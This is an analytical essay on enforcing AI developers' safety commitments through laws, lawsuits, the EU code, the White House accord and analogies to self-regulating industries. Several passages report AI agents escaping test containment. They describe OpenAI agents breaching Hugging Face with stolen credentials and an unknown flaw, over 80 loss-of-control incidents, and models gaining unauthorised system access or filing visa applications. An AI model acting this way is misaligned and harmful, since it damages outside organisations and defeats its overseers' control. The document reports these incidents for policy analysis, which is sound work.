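The framework must cover about ten subjects, including how the developer sets and tests for capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages catastrophic risks from models used only inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a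 summary of its assessments of risk from internal use.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to reduce the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

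In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as "High" in hacking ability, and the group read the company's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour in any such model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A court could choose between these readings, but the Midas Project couldn't ask one to impose the penalties in SB 53 and could only complain to the Attorney General and the press.

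### What signing the European code does

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. If the model poses a systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't say in detail how to do any of this. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides much of that detail.

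Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses to sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and requirements that it said went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Breaking the code isn't itself an offence, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest way to prove compliance, and the Commission considers commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

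The safety chapter gives signatories less freedom than SB 53 does. Their frameworks must address four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles a promise to pause, and Anthropic had already signed it when it removed its own pause promise from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The developer still decides what counts as acceptable, as it did under the old policy, but a regulator can now question the decision.

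The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. It can also examine models and restrict access to them. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman told reporters that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

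By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It asked after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the attacking. However, the duty to manage systemic risk would mean little for the most capable models if it began only at release.

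### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes developers for breaking frameworks they write themselves gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Suppose a developer is considering a strict promise that would earn it $10 million in goodwill. It intends to keep the promise but thinks there is a 10% chance it will fail, perhaps through an oversight. If it fails, there is a 50% chance that someone will find out and win in court.

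If the maximum fine is $1 million, the promise carries an expected penalty of $50,000 (0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million) and is still well worth making. If the maximum is $1 billion, the expected penalty is $50 million, and the developer does better by promising nothing. The larger fine is better at deterring breaches, but it also deters developers from making the promise. Duties set by law don't have this problem, because a developer can't avoid them by making no promise. Heavy penalties are therefore better suited to legal duties than to voluntary promises, which call for light ones.

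Legal penalties may have their greatest effect on how developers word their commitments. A developer can keep an impressive promise in its framework and still reduce its legal risk by adding "where appropriate". The law then punishes a developer that narrowly misses a clear promise, but gives a defence to one that does much worse under a vague promise.

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by dividing its commitments between two documents. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considered best practice, which could go beyond the law or differ from it. Two months later it removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. This did not change the framework that California required the company to follow.

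This looks like the result we would expect from the incentive, but it doesn't show that fear of fines made Anthropic promise less. A $1 million penalty is tiny for a company of its size, and Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping the pause would have applied without SB 53. Separating the documents may even have helped it to promise more. If every voluntary promise became a legal duty, lawyers would want to remove any that the company wasn't certain it could keep. But the separation also means that outsiders who read both documents have to work out which promises the state can enforce.

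The separation also gives Anthropic only limited protection. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a large developer makes them, and deception law applies to anything the company tells its customers. If Anthropic claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it wasn't, it could face a case under either law. Moving a promise out of the compliance framework mainly removes the simplest case, in which the state has to prove only that the company didn't follow the framework.

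Supporters of these laws reply that a developer can't reduce its framework to nothing. SB 53 lists the subjects it must cover, and the European code also names dangers and requires developers to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Publication helps too, because journalists and rivals can compare a framework with its previous version and with those of other developers. The developer must also explain any material change.

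The reply is convincing that minimum contents make developers address the required subjects, but less convincing that they make developers promise much about them. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses whether a model is dangerous, but doesn't set a level of danger at which the developer must stop. A developer could therefore cover all ten subjects and commit to very little. Publicity may not prevent this either, since Anthropic openly announced the end of its promise to pause and continued to grow.

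### Fines and revenue

The fines in these laws differ enormously in size.

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Deceiving customers | Usually none at first, then over $50,000 for each violation of an order | The FTC is investigating |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation | California's case against OpenAI is at an early stage |
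| SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a framework, hiding incidents, or false statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Similar failures in New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can impose fines |

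OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, or about $51,000 a minute. At that rate, it took in enough to cover the maximum fine under SB 53 in about 20 minutes, and the maximum under the RAISE Act in about an hour. If it earned the same amount every quarter, a European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $800 million, or 11 days' revenue.

The maximum European fine, 11 days' revenue, is enough to enforce some promises but not others. Suppose that a new model would increase a developer's revenue by 20%, and that a breach has a 50% chance of leading to the maximum fine. The expected fine is then about 5.5 days' revenue. Delaying the model by two weeks costs 2.8 days' revenue (14 × 0.2), so the developer would do better to accept the delay. Delaying it by a year costs 73 days' revenue, even before counting customers who leave for good, so the developer would rather risk the fine.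 The largest fine available anywhere can therefore enforce promises that require short delays, which are roughly the sort that leading developers have sometimes kept without a fine.

The Commission's power to take a model off the market is more threatening. If a fifth of a developer's revenue came from the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it 73 days' revenue, as much as the year's delay. But developers know that regulators may hesitate to use a sanction that would also hurt every European business relying on the model.

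Penalties that grow over time are another option. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September. It would create an AI safety board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation for each day the violation lasts. A violation that lasted a year could cost a company up to $91 million, which is far more than SB 53 allows for one violation but less than two days of OpenAI's revenue.

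Besides fining a company, a court can order it to change how it works, and evidence from the trial can lead customers and investors to bring their own claims. A company that seems indifferent to a $1 million penalty may still fight hard to avoid a public finding that it lied about safety.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over July's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customers' models or applications (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

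One of the state's two main claims is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company described its test environments as secure and closely monitored while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

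The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river. This claim doesn't depend on any promise, and the complaint supports it with a series of incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists cases involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, as well as one in which agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

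OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July. The first argument works better against the nuisance claim than against the deception claim, because if every laboratory struggles to contain its agents, a company that promised its customers containment may have been even more misleading. The reports and safeguards may persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, but they don't change what OpenAI said before the attack.

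The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law, not SB 53. California can bring violations of other laws into an unfair competition case. It also has a practical reason to prefer the Unfair Competition Law, which is older than SB 53 and sets no fixed limit on the total penalty. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's company and its parent foundation. If a judge counted 80 loss-of-control incidents as the violations, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers and counted each one as a violation, the total could reach $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

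California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court order to change the company's practices. The order may matter most, because it would turn OpenAI's safety assurances into duties to a court, which OpenAI couldn't rewrite by itself. It would work rather like the order that Facebook later paid $5 billion for breaking.

If the deception claim succeeded, it would establish that a developer's public statements about its internal testing must be true, even when the test involves a model that customers never use. That would be a major step towards enforcing voluntary commitments. If only the nuisance claim succeeded, the ruling would help protect the public from dangerous testing but wouldn't help enforce promises, because a developer that had promised nothing would be equally liable. If the two sides settled, OpenAI might accept strict terms,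 but other developers would learn little about what the law requires.

The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Now that the dispute is in court, a judge can punish the company if it withholds documents.

A few private plaintiffs had earlier brought a class action over the same attack, suing on behalf of many people with the same complaint. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs usually have to show that the defendant's conduct harmed them. If the attack affected only five datasets, few people may be able to show this. A win for the plaintiffs would establish that developers owe compensation to people their escaped agents harm, but it wouldn't necessarily decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

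Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, before California did, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on users. It brought ten claims and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request that was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, seeking an order to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, which nobody currently knows how to do with confidence.

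### The nonprofits' case against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They too rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

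- letting AI systems build ever better versions of themselves
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses people in general ability
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control

The list doesn't include breaking a promise. The groups instead use the companies' public statements as evidence that the companies know how dangerous their products are. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

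The groups first have to show that they are entitled to sue. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, and the groups argue that the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This argument has a precedent in a 2023 case, in which the California Supreme Court allowed an association of doctors to sue an insurer on similar grounds, as long as the association had spent the resources to protect its existing mission and not to prepare for the lawsuit.

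The plaintiffs will find it much harder to get the order they want, a freeze on five of the world's leading AI developers. California judges can decline to decide unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, as this one surely would. Nuisance law is flexible but unpredictable. California courts used it to hold paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought the trial judge had stretched nuisance law too far.

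If the groups won, they would establish that a court can forbid a kind of AI development even when no specific statute bans it and the developer has made no promise. This would make voluntary commitments less important. Even if the groups lost, executives who saw their warnings quoted against them would have a reason to stop giving any, just as a developer facing fines for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less. By 13 November no court had ruled on the case. A separate lawsuit accuses several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

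### Ethics as an escape from regulation

Some critics of voluntary commitments think companies make them largely to avoid laws like these. Ben Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, argued that companies and governments were using "ethics" as an easier alternative to legal rules. He also described "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles suit it. Wagner didn't reject ethical commitments altogether, but he wanted them to include independent outside oversight, a stable and justified list of standards, and a clear explanation of how they relate to the law.

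Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) examined 22 sets of guidelines and found that breaking them generally had no consequences. He argued that the guidelines could reassure the public and give legislators the impression that binding laws were unnecessary. He cited an experiment that presented software engineering students and professional developers with a series of ethical dilemmas. Those who had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body, chose no differently from those who hadn't.

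Some later events support these critics. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that an agency should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and made developers liable for some serious harms, arguing that such rules should be federal. The two positions can be consistent, but OpenAI's support for federal rules placed no obligations on it while no federal law was likely to pass.

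Other events since then fit the critics' account less well. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels used the companies' voluntary frameworks as a model for binding duties. If the frameworks were meant to prevent regulation, they failed, and they may have made regulation easier by showing what developers could be expected to do. The critics can fairly answer that the laws took years to arrive and that developers had already shaped their content.

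Opponents of early regulation worry that legislators will choose the wrong rules. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure and leaves the choice of safeguards to developers. This makes it less likely to impose either a harmful requirement or a useful one.

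Another concern is capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that were meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation commonly serves the industry it regulates. Large AI companies can afford compliance departments and small ones can't, so strict rules might protect the leaders from competition. SB 53 limits this danger by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. It does less to limit companies' influence over what the rules say, since the state enforces a framework that the company wrote. The risk of capture is a good reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but hardly a reason to prefer self-regulation, in which the industry writes all of them.

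The most influential objection in Washington is that regulation would help China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has avoided large-scale regulation for fear of harming American competitiveness. This is a serious argument against a freeze that binds only American companies, but a weak one against requiring a company to publish a document and follow it, when the maximum fine is what OpenAI earns in 20 minutes.

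The federal government could still override, or pre-empt, the states' AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for a legislative proposal to override many of them, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress had not regulated AI by mid-November 2026, though Swenson thinks this may change now that the Democrats have won control of Congress.

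A federal law might strengthen commitments by replacing the duties that states impose with stricter ones, or weaken them by abolishing those duties. Laws against deception would probably remain in force either way. The moratorium that the Senate rejected would largely have spared laws that apply to every industry, and California is using such a law against OpenAI.

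## Industries that police themselves

Without a federal AI law, the Trump administration has relied on self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules, with or without government backing. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies, stockbrokers and geneticists have all tried it. Some did much better than others, although the sceptical argument implies that self-regulation should fail because it leaves punishment to the companies that gain from breaches.

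### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

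The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who began thinking about it at a state dinner for China's president the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He sent round a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

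The accord fits on one page, apart from the signatures, and calls for four layers of control and audit. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through them:

1. Internal controls monitor what a frontier model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
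2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but the companies committed to the steps whether or not that happens (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

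### How far the accord binds

The accord partly meets the first of the five conditions for an enforceable commitment, which is that the wording settles what would count as a breach. A company with no outside auditor would clearly be in breach, but people can disagree about whether a company's controls are "robust". The auditor requirement is also loose, since a company that hired an auditor for one afternoon a year wouldn't clearly have broken its word.

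Outsiders can probably find out whether a company has an auditor, but they are much less likely to learn what the auditor found, because the reports go to a committee of the company's board. The company also chooses the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors under-reported pollution.

The weakest point is standing, the right to bring a complaint. The companies made their promise to one another and to a president, and no court or agency has the job of hearing complaints about it. The FTC could act only if a company lied to customers about having had an audit.

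A company that breaks the accord would lose some goodwill and might anger the President. But the government punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use, so a company can't assume that the President will direct his anger at the least safe developers. On the day of the signing, Trump also promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

On the fifth condition, no company can rewrite the accord alone, because it has six other signatories, including the President. But a company doesn't need to rewrite it, because each one sets its own internal controls and can stop following the accord whenever it likes.

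### What the signatories have done since

Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would catch people misusing AI, as Duball noticed. Five days later, Trump named the FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had represented the Pentagon in negotiations with Anthropic.

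The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). It told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 15 October it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

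The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and they agreed on one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

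These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, and a company without an answer will have missed its own deadline. But Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so an audit could take years without breaching it. The last promise is weaker still, because it only requires a company to aim to hold a meeting.

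Some of the signatories have made further promises. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles in December. These ten voluntary principles for responsible development followed a meeting with King Charles III. Microsoft, which had stayed out of the American accord, also signed them.

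### Supporters and critics

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He had made similar arguments for weeks. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also thinks developers should answer for their products through liability law and shouldn't need government approval to release them, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

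Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord a more qualified welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought that it left other questions unanswered. This is more than routine praise for light regulation, because two months earlier he had criticised a voluntary government framework for testing AI. He objected in *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone* that the White House hadn't worked out what the testing was for, and that a framework that was voluntary and unpublished wouldn't reassure the public.

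Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the whole approach. He says the only way to reduce the harm is through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions at the public's expense. He and Sacks both want liability, but they disagree about whether it is enough and whether it would make a company careful before an accident happens.

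Basu mentions evidence that supports the critics. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI therefore already had people doing something like the second layer's job, and their superiors overruled them. The fourth layer might help, because the internal team would report to independent directors as well as to the executives it was criticising, but only if those directors were willing to overrule the executives.

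### Chemical plants

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and in the late 1980s their trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. Every member had to adopt the codes.

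In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They used the reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions, covering thousands of chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size and type.

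Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with dirtier plants had also been more likely to join, as we would expect if they wanted the programme's reputation more than its discipline. The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes, but it hadn't done so, and it didn't then require outside inspections. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

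Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't prove that membership slowed their progress, but it does make a large benefit unlikely. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using a different method, found in 2013 that members' plants polluted about 16% more than similar plants outside the programme, but that members had fewer accidents. This is plausibly because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while a slow leak mostly doesn't. The association later began requiring outside certification.

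### Nuclear power stations

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. All of them joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees described how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that one more bad accident anywhere could close every plant in the country.

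INPO sends a team of inspectors, some borrowed from other plants, to each site every year or two. The team grades the plant, and INPO keeps the grade from the public but reveals it to the other companies' chief executives at an annual meeting, with the executive responsible for the worst plant in the room. A poor grade can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the plants share an insurer that takes the grades into account.

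Embarrassment didn't always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees thinks INPO's influence depended on the threat of action by the Commission, which INPO seldom needed to mention.

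The plants did get safer. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a decade later. But the Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Rees's evidence comes mostly from interviews and documents, and he had no group of plants outside INPO to compare with its members. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, inspectors from both organizations also missed acid corrosion that had eaten almost through the reactor's lid by the time workers discovered it in 2002.

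### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines their firms and fines, suspends or expels those that break the rules. Brokers' fees fund it. FINRA is probably the best-known example of self-regulation in the United States, although its power comes from the government.

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades shares for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body. Expulsion therefore puts a firm out of business, whereas a chemical company that left Responsible Care, its industry's voluntary safety program, could still make chemicals. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the Commission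 had reviewed the case. The court thought a private body probably can't use so much power without government supervision.

Even with this power, FINRA doesn't stop all misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Researchers could learn this only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, whereas INPO doesn't publish its grades.

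### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some worried about creating a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from viruses that cause tumours or infect animals.

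As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause. It lasted about seven months, until some 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with recommended precautions, which were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The next year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines for the institutions it funded. Martin Cline of the University of California lost federal grants for treating two patients with recombinant DNA without permission in 1980.

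This is the most encouraging of the four cases because scientists voluntarily gave up work that could have made them famous. But they stopped for seven months, which is closer to OpenAI's two-week pause than to the years of delay that Anthropic might have faced under its old promise. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. They also depended on funders and journals, which could have shut out anyone who cheated. Hardly any companies were involved yet, and Genentech, the first important one, opened in 1976.

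### Why some industries succeeded

| Case | Members | Power over members | Does one failure hurt everyone? | Government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Nearly 200 companies | Could expel, but didn't | Accidents do, emissions mostly don't | Regulated pollution, but didn't enforce the codes | No sign of less pollution, fewer accidents |
| INPO | Every company with a nuclear plant, about 55 | Shame and insurance costs | Yes | Could close a plant | Much safer plants, partly thanks to regulators |
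| FINRA | More than 3,000 firms | Fines and expulsion | Only partly | Makes membership compulsory | Real penalties, but repeat offenders remain |
| DNA pause | A small number of laboratories | Disapproval, and perhaps loss of grants | Yes | Paid for the research | Apparently complete compliance for seven months |
| White House accord | Six companies | None | Partly | Opposes most regulation | Too early to tell |

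A shared reputation gives companies a reason to watch each other, but it doesn't give each company enough reason to behave responsibly. Suppose six firms make the same kind of product, and one could save $100 million a year by skipping precautions. Skipping them raises the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point a year, and an accident would cost every firm $5 billion in lost business. The careless firm's expected loss is $50 million a year, so it gains $50 million on balance, while the other five have a combined expected loss of $250 million.

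The five would willingly spend some of that $250 million on inspecting the sixth, and a penalty of just over $50 million would be enough to deter it, but they need a way to impose it. The nuclear companies could rely on their insurer and on a regulator that might close a plant. The chemical companies had the motive after Bhopal but didn't use what power they had.

The number of firms matters because inspection benefits everyone, including firms that don't pay for it. When there are only six firms, each can see that the system will collapse if it stops contributing, but when there are hundreds, each can hope that the others will do the work. This is one reason stockbrokers needed a law to make them join.

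The nuclear companies had another advantage over AI developers because they rarely competed with each other for customers. In the 1980s an American electricity company usually had its region to itself and could often pass its costs on to customers. A plant manager could show a visiting team from another company everything he knew without losing customers. If Anthropic's engineers inspected OpenAI's training methods, they would learn how to compete with it.

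### A standards body for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis published an essay proposing a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. CNN traced the talks to Hassabis's essay. The accord two weeks later did not create such a body, although its regular meetings on standards could be a first step. Three of the signatories have belonged to a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023, but it can't punish them.

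FINRA is a demanding model because its inspections are backed by law. If the new body copied the inspections without the law, a developer that failed a test could resign and release its model anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a plan that would avoid this. Testing would be voluntary at first, but once the process had proved itself, companies would have to take part to deploy their models in the United States. The requirement would also apply to foreign developers that want American customers. It is still undecided who would pay for the body and whether companies could refuse it access to their models.

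The industry can't easily create the missing penalty by itself. Its members could agree not to do business with a developer that the body expels, which would be a serious threat if it meant losing access to Nvidia's chips. But rivals who jointly shut out a competitor may be breaking competition law. In 1941 the US Supreme Court struck down a scheme in which dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their work, even though the designers said they were only preventing theft. FINRA can expel brokerage firms because Congress gave it that role.

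Congress could attach a penalty to expulsion without making membership compulsory. For example, it could protect members from some lawsuits over what users do with their models, and withdraw that protection from any developer the body expels. This would give developers a reason to join and stay, but it would weaken liability, the one discipline that both Sacks and Pascal favour.

Other proposals focus on giving outsiders access. Amodei wants outside teams to have "employee-like access" to check whether companies are keeping their commitments, and OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test each other's models, which resembles INPO's visiting teams except that these companies are competitors. The FRONTIER Act would do the most for enforcement because a developer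 couldn't dismiss evaluators when it disliked their findings.

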